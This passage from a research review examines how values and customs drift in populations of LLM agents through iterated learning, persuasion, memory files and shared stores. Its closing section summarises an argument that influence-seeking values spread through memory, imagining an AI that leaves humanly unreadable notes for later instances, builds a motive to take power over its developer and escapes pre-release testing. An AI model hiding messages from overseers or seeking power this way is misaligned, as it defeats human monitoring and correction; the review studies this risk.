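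Tanaka ran groups of 8 and 800 agents on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with "Dog" and "Cat" as the possible names. The winning name varied between runs with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

Further experiments tested the timing with groups of 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents chose among three meaningless five-letter labels and saw only the last ten messages they had received. In both models, as groups got larger, early drift fell and the time to agreement rose, both roughly with the square of group size, as the theory predicts. Each data point came from only five runs, and the times cover only runs that ended in agreement, so the slowest runs are missing. Tanaka also had to estimate *α* from the results.

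If these results extend to norms, a large population of copies should drift more predictably than a small one, because the copies' shared bias decides the outcome. The outcome can still be hard to foresee, because the bias may be too small to detect easily. It would take about 160,000 answers to distinguish a speaker that chooses "Cat" 50.25 per cent of the time from one that chooses evenly.

Tanaka's model has no prior that draws agents back after they have agreed. If every message in every agent's memory is "Cat", the agents keep using it. Bayesian chains can drift randomly in the same way. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths mathematically linked these chains to neutral evolution, in which variants spread by chance. In their model, the prior covers possible mixtures of variants and can favour either consistency or variety. When two customs are equally good, a fixed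 prior that favours consistency can hold a population to one custom at a time without determining which.

### Tests on language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a model with fixed weights returns to a prior. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. If the model learns roughly as a Bayesian does, its last answers should depend on what its weights encode about lifespans, not on the starting age.

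The lifespan answers settled after about two steps. For the other questions, on topics such as film takings, baking times and the strength of causes, chains took one to eleven steps to settle. The results mostly resembled human priors from similar experiments, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare some of them by eye from published graphs. GPT-4 did better than people at estimating the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans.

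In one set of chains, GPT-4 was told how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and predicted the number in another hundred. Its predictions moved towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails, and Zhu and Griffiths took this pattern to be GPT-4's prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose the model has no starting bias about coins and repeats the proportion it saw. If it sees three heads in ten, it predicts thirty in a hundred. The next ten flips are drawn at random using that proportion, so they may contain two heads or four, and the model then repeats the new proportion. Eventually, a set of ten contains no heads or only heads, and the chain stays in that state.

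Varying the starting point distinguishes the two explanations. A chain that returns to a prior ends in the same place from any start, whereas a chain that copies proportions and starts from three heads in ten has a 30 per cent chance of ending on all heads. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, followed the copying pattern closely. Two Claude models and a Llama model each ended in the same place from every start, and the Claude models centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always ended on all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. On lifespans, every model converged whatever the starting age.

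A frozen model can therefore behave either way, depending on the task. When it has relevant knowledge, as with lifespans, its weights seem to pull the chain back. If it only copies, the chain drifts at random and the average stays where it started, much as it does when people's priors follow their culture. How far frozen weights limit drift in a custom probably depends on whether training gave the model a preference about that custom.

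In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed whole texts, rather than numbers, down chains of LLM agents. They took 20 human-written texts and had six models rephrase them, take inspiration from them or continue them. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. The researchers ran five 50-step chains for every combination of text, task and model, and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

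They wanted to find attractors, the values towards which a property moves from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the last text's score from the first's:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is 0, the starting text makes no difference, and if it is 1, differences between starting texts survive in full. The attractor lies at *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. For example, the researchers measured difficulty roughly in years of schooling. With invented values of 8 for *I* and 0.2 for *s*, the attractor would be at 10 years. A text that needs 20 years of schooling would end at 12, and one that needs 5 would end at 9.

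Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. An attractor requires only an *s* below 1, which even slightly lossy copying would produce, so the differences in strength are more informative than the presence of attractors. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest, so models drift more towards their own tendencies when the instructions leave them more freedom. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell almost to zero.

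Extra training to follow instructions also changed the attractors in two models. The pull away from toxic text seemed stronger afterwards, and the attractors for length and difficulty had moved. A model's output after one step was a poor guide to the whole chain. In one task, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

This supports the view that weights set limits, but not the idea that chains return to a Bayesian prior. Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that models have priors as people do, and they use "attractor" to mean the point where a repeated transformation settles. Every agent in a chain also received the same instruction, so that point depends on the instruction as well as the weights, and a population that rewrites its own instructions could move it.

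The models in all these tests are now old. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to study what is lost when agents pass knowledge along a chain. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and passed the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

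All six models learned less in the chain, where the notes lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from its full history. Chains in which each newcomer received the complete record did as well as a single agent, so replacing the agent did not cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note from the previous note. In the games with the largest losses, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss when the writer could also consult the records of all earlier rounds.

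Liu connects this to a prediction from iterated learning that learners who each see only their predecessor's output will lose evidence and move towards what they already expect. The experiment clearly shows only the first effect, the loss of evidence, and it measured knowledge of rules, not norms. For norms, the corresponding risk is that if the reasons for a custom take several sessions to become clear, the custom will disappear from the notes before any agent understands it.

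*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated in-context learning amplifies a model's prior biases if that learning is approximately Bayesian. It also notes that passing on more data slows the amplification without stopping it, as in the village example, where the return took longer with three greetings but still happened.

### How real agents break the assumptions

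Agents can learn from a file that stays in place for the whole life of a chain, as well as from the previous agent's output. Suppose every newcomer to the village also reads an old charter that supports B, and trusts it as much as one greeting. The charter lowers the probability of A from 70 to 11 per cent before the newcomer sees any greetings. The chain then settles at 11 per cent, although the learners' original prior has not changed. If somebody removes the charter, the chain moves back towards 70 per cent with the same half-life as before.

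So a permanent note can act as part of the prior. Weights and permanent notes together determine where the culture settles, so frozen weights alone don't guarantee a narrow range. Anyone who can edit a file that all the agents read can change where the culture settles for the whole population.

The models also leave out evidence from the world. Villagers in the example learn about greetings only from other villagers, but an agent that follows a bad rule for handling refunds may receive complaints. Like the prior, such evidence enters anew in each generation, and it can sustain a custom that neither the weights nor the notes would have produced. This would probably keep practical habits close to what works, but it would have less effect on values whose consequences the agents never see.

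Tanaka's agents meet at random and choose among meaningless labels. Real agents may exchange notes mainly within one team or company, so separate groups could settle on different customs even with identical weights. Norms also have meanings that the model has been trained to favor or reject, so an exactly neutral choice is less likely than with made-up words. None of the tests above measured how an agent's values shift during a long conversation.

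The convergence theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior. Copies of one model come closer to meeting this assumption than any group of people, but different instructions can make even identical copies interpret the same evidence differently. Populations that mix models are further from meeting it. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and colleagues on chains that combine learners with different biases. The stronger biases came to dominate, a pattern summed up as "extremists win", although the result did not reflect those biases in any simple way. If agents from several companies share notes, the model with the strongest preference about a norm may therefore have more influence than the model with the most copies.

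## What experiments on AI agents have measured

Most experiments measure a model's expressed values, meaning the answers it gives and the actions it chooses. Researchers have reported changes in these values from 2 per cent to more than 70 per cent while the weights stayed fixed, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they did to the models.

### Argument and reading in a single session

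Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the same question again. In the simplest version, the model had to choose between two opposing statements. A shift is the difference between two probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) → *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, ∅ is an empty context and *c* is the text that has built up in between.

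The researchers also asked for ratings from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and calculated:

shift = *s* × (*y*_after − *y*_before)

The sign *s* is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. If a model moves from 80 to 55, the shift is −1 × (55 − 80) = 25. A positive shift means that the model moved toward the opposite side. To test behaviour, Geng and colleagues had the models choose actions that imply a stance, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy with veganism.

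Between the two questions, the models did one of four things. In debates, two models from different families argued about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a possibly unsafe request. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer. In the reading task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, and in the research task, they searched for material themselves. After either task, they answered political survey questions.

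The table shows how often Geng and colleagues found a change, with stated answers listed before actions. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on relevant facts.

| Activity | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% / 40.6% | 24.9% / 40.0% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 72.7% / 43.3% | 27.2% / 37.8% | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% / 10.1% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 27.2% / 23.3% |
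| Research | 1.7% / 9.9% | 10.6% / 14.9% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

In debate, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated answers, so a questionnaire alone would have overstated its stability. The stated answers mostly changed in the early rounds, while the actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

Reading moved the models towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models' initial answers were mostly progressive and so had more room to move that way. A text's general framing may matter more than its arguments about a survey topic. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest to each survey topic in a set of conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 90 per cent of cases, the same as with the full texts. Results for DeepSeek-V3.1 were less consistent.

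These percentages include any answers that the models would have changed if simply asked again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often this happens in nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their tasks included judging whether a text was toxic and whether an AI had written it. Asking again, or changing something irrelevant in the prompt, altered 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25 to 71 per cent, and a persuader that adapted its arguments altered 62 to 91 per cent, depending on the task.

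So the newer models were still easy to sway, although several of them have since been replaced. The Meta researchers chose items that models were likely to be uncertain about, and they switched off extended reasoning in the OpenAI and Claude models. They also tested verdicts, which are not quite the same as values. The most effective opening move was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, which immediately overturned about 27 per cent of verdicts. An agent in a large population might often see real agreement among other agents, which could well have a similar effect.

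*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. In five-turn conversations, the ten models it tested typically started neutral and drifted towards the user's side. When the user asked directly for their opinion, they tended to begin by saying they had none. Some of the measured shifts may show a model moving from neutral to taking a side, which is a smaller change than reversing a value.

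Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately, and they say they do not know how long the shifts last. Clearing the context should undo the shifts, but it is much less clear whether they would last if the argument stayed in the context and the model spent the next fifty messages on something else.

### Assigned values over several conversations

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned AI agents values to role-play and tested whether the agents kept them. They built about 1,200 personas, or character descriptions, from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a biography, a style of arguing and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security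 first, to self-expression.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. Pairs of agents from different cultures held about 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the software added a summary, including any change of stance, to the agent's memory, which the agent used in its next conversation. Each agent had about six conversations, and another model judged the values the agents expressed.

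More than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values clearly in their first two conversations. About 44 per cent succeeded with GPT-4o, 45 per cent with Gemini and 32 per cent with Gemma. Few agents drifted after that (1.9 per cent with GPT-4o, 3.9 per cent with Gemini and 6.4 per cent with Gemma).

Both results can be true at once. Suppose an agent would score 30 on a scale of values from its weights alone, and is assigned a persona that should score 80. With the persona, it scores 55 and stays there for six conversations, so it is 25 points short of its assigned score but has not drifted.

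One reading is that the weights influence agents strongly, so a persona can only partly change the values they express. All three models erred in the same direction, which supports this reading. The researchers had assigned 10.3 per cent of agents to the combination of traditional and survival values, but by the end between 18.4 and 39.2 per cent expressed it. This is puzzling, though, because earlier studies mostly found that language models lean towards Western, liberal views. The topics may partly explain it, since many concerned jobs, prices and benefits, which prompt talk about economic security.

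The other explanation is weak role-play, where the model could express the values but the persona prompt elicited them poorly. Atif and colleagues tested this by removing the biographies and giving agents only their positions on the two scales. The success rate rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini. Since the weights were the same, much of the original failure seems to have come from the prompt. However, this test used just 82 personas, with a different mix of values, and Gemma still reached only 39 per cent. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the weights also determine how well a model can play a part.

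The low drift figures also call for some caution. The researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would have only a small effect on the measurement. Each agent was also given its persona again in every conversation, much as every newcomer to the imaginary village reads the charter. An agent without such a reminder might drift more.

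### Norms learned through memory

Agents can also learn norms that nobody has assigned to them. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, placed small models in social situations from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The learner had to get something from another character, who would grant it only if the learner followed a local norm that nobody had explained. Afterwards, a judge gave the learner a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1. In the most successful set-up, the learner then wrote down the norms it had inferred, such as presenting business cards with both hands, and read its most relevant notes before the next encounter.

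All six models behaved more appropriately with these notes than without them. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, averaged 0.34 with notes and 0.13 without. Most of the improvement came by the second encounter. In a longer run, the average rose only from 0.21 to 0.35 over five encounters. The notes also raised scores in situations the model had not met before, by 0.12 points for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

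The most useful test for the analogy used norms that contradict what a model learned in training. The researchers reversed some real customs, for example by replacing respect for seniors with respect for children. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.42 on these norms without notes and −0.03 with them. The improvement was nearly twice as large as for real customs, but it comes from only 15 scenarios, and a score near zero means that the agent still broke the norms about as often as it followed them. Notes can therefore move behavior well away from the default set by the weights, even in a small model. Unlike cultural drift, however, this experiment pushed the agents in one direction by giving them a score after every session.

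Memories can also distort unrelated choices. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with biased memories to agents with neutral ones, and counted how often each group chose worse settings for a task. Biased memories degraded the choices of every model in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85 per cent of the effect when the memories came from a different scenario with the same type of bias, so a habit that an agent picks up in one job could affect how it does another.

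### Selection among inherited prompts

A population's stored text can also change because people or programs copy some versions more than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied this with groups of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents solved one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). They had no memory, received no feedback and were not told the rules of the market.

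Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit per output token and nothing for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

In the market that charged for tokens, agents wrote an average of 309 tokens at the start. An agent that wrote that many lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and lasted until the seventeenth, so its prompt had more chances to spread. By the end, the prompts in this market were instructions to stay silent and show no working. The market never rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because the model calculates better when it writes out the steps.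 In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. Each round, they replaced two random agents with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten copies of other random agents' prompts. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but it could also mean that Claude tends to add helpful detail whenever it rewrites a prompt. If so, selection explains only about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. The rest would come from a bias in Claude's weights, of the kind that accumulates along a chain of learners.

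Sampling drift also occurred in the neutral condition, where chance alone left fewer than seven of the 20 founding prompts, on average, with descendants after 25 rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder in eight runs out of ten.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a forerunner of this experiment, which Vallinder and Hughes ran in 2024. Agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The difference suggests that the weights influenced how the culture changed, but without a neutral condition we can't tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from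 the way each model rewrites advice. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues also found systematic differences between models in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), where agents had to share a limited resource and vote on rules for using it.

### An open community

Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to one another, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It is a less controlled test of frozen weights because people configure the agents and may switch them to a newer model at any time.

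*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 of the platform's topical communities over 18 weeks. The communities' vocabularies became more distinct, and in many of the specialised ones, posts grew more alike. These changes came mostly from who joined and who left, rather than from agents picking up local customs. Agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not become more similar to one another. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the community they joined (0.47) than to a random alternative (0.34). Agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

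A community can therefore change its culture without any of its members changing. Frozen weights limit this kind of change only by limiting what any one agent is likely to write. The process resembles cohort replacement in human societies, except that the new agents arrive with instructions written by people.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 regularly active agents over nearly five months. Each agent's output became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like that of other agents. Li, Han and colleagues had found that the platform as a whole grew more diverse. Lai and colleagues compared each post with the five most similar posts by other agents, while Li, Han and colleagues compared random posts from different communities. If agents gather into separate clusters, both results can be right, because each post's closest matches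 become more similar to it while random pairs become less similar.

Some of the variety on Moltbook comes from the agents' human owners. In interviews and a survey, owners of the more original agents tended to value novelty, supply unusual material and revise it when the output became repetitive. Without that input, the agents might have converged more.

Studies disagree about how much individual agents respond to one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents showed strong inertia in the site's early weeks and responded little to feedback or conversation partners. *MoltNet* (2026), which covered 148,000 agents over one month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their posts then moved away from their stated personas. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can move away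 from its persona without becoming more like the agents around it.

It is also uncertain how much Moltbook's agents remember. Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents seem to have no explicit autobiographical memory, while Li, Li and Zhou list them as having memory. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), OpenClaw, the software behind these agents, gives each one a memory file and a session that persists between visits. Most agents could probably have kept notes, but nobody knows how many used them well. All the large studies also tracked wording and topics, which can change in a community even if its values don't.

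### Deleting part of the memory

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed agents' memories and tested again. They put 13 separate agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on identical simulated islands with blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Every hour, the software cleared each agent's context and reset its island, but kept its files.

Over thirty hours, agents with the same weights and the same starting files developed quite different habits. Several climbed to the island's highest point. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and made pictures out of blocks on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it checked its list of past pictures and chose something new, such as an anchor and later a sailboat to go with it.

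The researchers then erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' memory files and compared each agent with an intact copy. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without that note, it went from building six five-block towers in an hour to building two, the most that the island's original twelve blocks allow. Its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers once the note was gone. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, the third agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

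Return can therefore be quick, complete and selective for skills and factual beliefs. Cloos and colleagues did not test this for values or for habits such as the daily picture. Their agents also never interacted, unlike the groups that shared a decaying text store in Jones and Hauert's experiment, so nothing they learned was culture in the strict sense.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Nearly all the experiments measured the range of drift in some form, but only one removed stored memories and tested whether the agent then returned to its earlier behavior.

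| Study | Range of what | Speed | Memory cleared and agents retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Opinions and actions | Over 2 to 10 rounds | No |
| *Jagged Judges* | Verdicts | Over 10 turns | No |
| Atif and colleagues | Assigned values | Roughly, over about 6 conversations | No |
| Liu, Reichart and Korhonen | Following norms | Over 3 to 5 encounters | No, but they also tested models without memory |
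| Pilgrim and colleagues | Accuracy and length of answers | Over 25 rounds | No, and the agents had no memory beyond their prompts |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Language | Over 18 weeks | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Variety of output | Over nearly 5 months | No |
| Cloos and colleagues | Skills and beliefs | Over 30 hours | Yes, for single items |

How often a model changes its stated answers depends a lot on the kind of pressure it faces. GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent of its answers when another model argued with it and 1.7 per cent after doing its own research. The questions were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. An agent's everyday work is probably more like research than a ten-round argument, except when other agents have a reason to persuade it.

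The agents with World Values Survey personas drifted little even though, like the debating models, they discussed disagreements and could try to persuade each other. Their personas stayed in their prompts throughout, while the debating models had only the default opinions they acquired in training. The low drift rate for assigned values may therefore be due more to the persistent prompt than to the weights, and it is poor evidence of how far default values would move.

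The studies also measured change differently. Geng and colleagues counted every switch between two opposing statements, and a model close to the middle can switch after a small nudge. Atif and colleagues counted only changes in a broad orientation across many topics, so an agent could change its view of remote work several times without becoming more secular. Similarly, in panel studies of people, confidence in particular leaders changes much more than religious identification does.

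Agents do not necessarily change more over many sessions than in one. Within a session, every argument stays in the context, but later sessions may receive only a summary. Change accumulates when influences act in the same direction each time, as with the reputation scores, the markets, and the slight shared bias in Tanaka's naming games. Influences from random partners with different views may largely cancel out.

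None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for the genome-culture analogy: a population of agents with only its default values, doing ordinary work for months through shared notes. Researchers would need to test the population's values at the start, after months of work, and again with the notes deleted. The last test would reveal any influence that had survived outside the notes, for example in an edited system prompt. A harder test would keep the notes and remove only the pressure that had changed them. If the values then returned toward the defaults without intervention, the weights would be helping to restore them. Otherwise, restoring them would depend on someone noticing the change and deleting the right files.

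## What changes when culture is kept in files

The case for premise 4 also rests on the fact that people and software can do things to a file that nobody can do to the synapses that hold a person's manners. A developer can copy a memory file exactly, erase it, restore last month's version or merge it with another. Outsiders can read the file without the agent's help, and a thousand copies of a model can use it at the same time.

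### One norm in two companies

Suppose two furniture retailers answer customers in group chats. One employs a thousand people, and the other runs a thousand instances (running copies) of one model. At each company, a customer complains after watching two colleagues disagree, and whoever handles the complaint concludes that you should never correct a colleague in front of a customer.

In the human company, the norm spreads through example, gossip and occasional reprimands. If the number of followers doubles every month, the norm reaches everyone in about ten months. People also adopt different versions of it. Some still correct a colleague about prices, and others extend the rule to emails.

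In the AI company, an agent writes the lesson into a shared file on Monday morning. Every instance that starts a session afterward reads the same sentence, so all thousand could be following the lesson by Tuesday.

A year later, both companies discover that customers have been ordering the wrong parts because nobody corrected bad advice. The human company announces a new policy. Some employees change at once, but others still hesitate to speak up, and newcomers pick up the habit from them. Even if no newcomer did, and a fifth of the staff left each year, about half of the people with the habit would still be there after three years.

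The AI company deletes the sentence. Sessions already under way may keep it in their context windows until they end, but new sessions start without it. Agents may also have copied the norm into private notes and reply templates during the year, sometimes in different words, so a search for the original sentence would miss some copies. An agent that reads old chats in which nobody corrects anyone might infer the norm again. The shared file made the norm spread much faster, but also made it much easier to reverse, provided the company finds the other traces.

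### Copying a memory

Exact copying keeps a culture close to where it started, so most of the change comes from rewriting. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas along chains of agents and wiped the agents' contexts between sessions, so an idea could last only through files. Ideas changed when agents retold them in their own words, as when a message about agents' dependence on American technology turned into a note about the operating system they ran on. Ideas that agents copied word for word were better preserved. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) likewise found no measurable decay over 15 steps in goals that agents kept in memory, but about a third of the new texts those agents wrote left the goal out.

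Copying a whole memory can also change one agent a great deal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents socialise on three simulated platforms without giving them a goal. All ran on the same model, but each had its own persona and wrote its own memories. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to personality tests were far from everyone else's. They then gave ordinary agents either its memory or its persona.

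Across twenty recipients, either swap moved an agent's test results about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, and the memory swap moved them slightly farther. When the researchers restarted a world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. All twenty recipients had the same extreme donor, though, and a milder donor's memory might have less effect. The donor had also written its memories in character, so they carried some of its persona.

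A person might need years among new companions to change as much as an agent can by copying files. But copying only spreads a culture that already exists, so it changes individual agents a lot without adding anything new to the population's culture.

### Erasing, restoring, merging and sharing

Restoring a backup of a population's notes is more selective than deleting them all, because it returns the notes to their state on a particular date. Anthropic's memory system for managed agents lets developers roll back the memory store or remove individual content from its history. The system's log records which agent and session each memory came from.

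Suppose a bad norm enters the store in March and a useful lesson in April. Restoring the February version removes both. Deleting only the March entry keeps the lesson, but the lesson may depend on the norm if agents wrote it while following it. Either method makes it possible to return to an earlier culture at any time. A country can't fully do this, because reinstating an old constitution doesn't bring back the citizens who grew up under it. Neither method limits how far a culture can drift while nobody is checking.

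Human groups usually take generations to merge their cultures through migration, trade and marriage, but software can combine lessons from many agents overnight. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process, also called "dreaming", that reviews the sessions and memories of many agents and updates their memory stores with patterns it finds, such as ways of working that agents converge on. Developers can approve the changes first or let the process make them automatically.

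Merging files makes separate groups more alike, and it can erase a minority's custom if nobody keeps the original files. Because a model does the rewriting, any bias it has affects all the merged files at once. If it slightly prefers polite notes, every team's notes become a little more polite on the same night.

Chance matters more when agents share one file. In a large population whose members learn from each other in pairs, as in Tanaka's naming game, luck averages out. But if all the agents follow the same file, a single unlucky entry reaches every one of them, and the population drifts as erratically as a very small one, however many agents it contains.

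*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* distinguishes two ways to view agents that share a store of files. Writing to the store is communication if each agent counts as an individual, but if the whole group counts as one thinker, the store is more like part of its internal state. Adding a norm to the file would then be different in kind from a custom spreading through a village, and more like one person changing their mind. This second view fits best when every agent can write to the same file. Anthropic's stores can instead be read-only for a whole organisation, with a separate writable store for each user, which gives many small cultures a common text.

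### Culture in a store that decays

Files do not have to preserve culture unchanged. Jones and Hauert built a store whose contents decayed, so agents could keep a tradition going only by rewriting it. Each group of three agents combined models from Google, Moonshot and, in half the runs, Anthropic. The agents had instructions to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work. Each of the ten runs lasted 100 cycles, and each agent took one turn per cycle.

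After every cycle, the software corrupted letters and digits in old entries. The probability rose with an entry's age in cycles, *t*, along an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*t* − 10)))

This is about 3 per cent after three cycles and 50 per cent after ten. It passes 95 per cent at about sixteen cycles, when the software deleted the entry.

Each group coped with the corruption of stored text in its own way. Some kept adding to a few long entries, and between 38 and 52 per cent of the text they read was corrupted. Others wrote fresh entries each cycle and read them in the next, which reduced the corrupted share to between 5 and 18 per cent. Two groups relied heavily on the entries' names, which stayed readable until deletion. One of the two created 1,690 different names, and agents never read many of the entries behind them.

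To find out whether anything outlasted the store, Jones and Hauert looked for names, phrases and invented words that stayed in use for at least 20 cycles. They separated terms that appeared in more than one run, since these might have come from the models' tendencies instead of a group's tradition. Some names of characters and places lasted for almost an entire run, while invented words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles. They also compared the themes of passages written more than 15 cycles apart. In all ten runs, themes recurred in a more structured way than in shuffled versions of the same text.

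Jones and Hauert interpret this through the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who held that culture lasts because people keep reconstructing it, each with their own biases, and not because they copy it perfectly. A story in the decaying store resembles an oral tradition in this respect, so culture kept as text can still drift the way human culture does. Exact copying and reliable storage make more of a difference than text does, and this store was not reliable. The researchers ran no groups without decay, so they cannot tell whether decay caused the agents to organise their writing as they did. They also measured recurring words and themes, which could persist even if the values in the stories changed.

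### What notes fail to carry

A note contains only what its writer understood, however well it is preserved. In Liu's handover experiment, each game came with a complete list of its hidden rules, so every note could be checked fact by fact. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was also right in the next 89 per cent of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. Agents corrected a wrong statement 16 per cent of the time and repeated it 60 per cent of the time.

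Even if a fact has an 89 per cent chance of surviving each handover, it has only about an even chance of surviving six, assuming no later agent rediscovers it. A file that nobody rewrites would still contain the fact after six thousand handovers.

The loss was greatest for rules that took a long time to work out. On a five-point scale, chains of GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 points in games that a single agent with full memory solved within two rounds, but 1.01 points in games that the agent solved after the fourth round or never. Asking for a different kind of note barely helped, but on the ten games with the largest losses, allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised the average score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the writer had room for observations it could not yet explain.

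The design supports these comparisons well because each version of the chain met the same situations in the same order and differed from the next version in only one respect. However, the highest recovery rates for writers who could consult all the earlier records came from games that Liu selected for their large losses, some of which were probably large by chance. Across all 56 games, the same access recovered about 61 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

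People may do better at this. Liu based the design on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people left messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as well as individuals who could keep playing. The games were different, and the human players did not face a new layout each time, so the results are not directly comparable.

A short note can preserve a norm after the reason for it is lost. An employee who remembers the original complaint at the furniture company can see it was about embarrassment, and will still speak up when a customer is about to order the wrong part, but an agent that has only the note may not. Files could prevent this loss better than brains can, because a company can keep every conversation for agents to consult, but the agents have to use those records when they write their notes.

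### Values that promote their own spread

Some values may spread because of what they lead agents to do. In Redwood Research's essay on memetic spread, Alex Mallen argues that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later agents share its values, while an agent that likes short sentences does not. Influence-seeking values should therefore be over-represented in what agents write to shared memory. Mallen thinks many of these values are dangerous.

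He imagines an AI that sometimes notices it dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note for later instances in a form that people cannot read. Over many sessions, the concern might grow into a motive for taking power over the developer. Tests before release would probably miss this because the model would rarely or never have behaved that way by then, and testers cannot easily recreate a memory that took months to build up.

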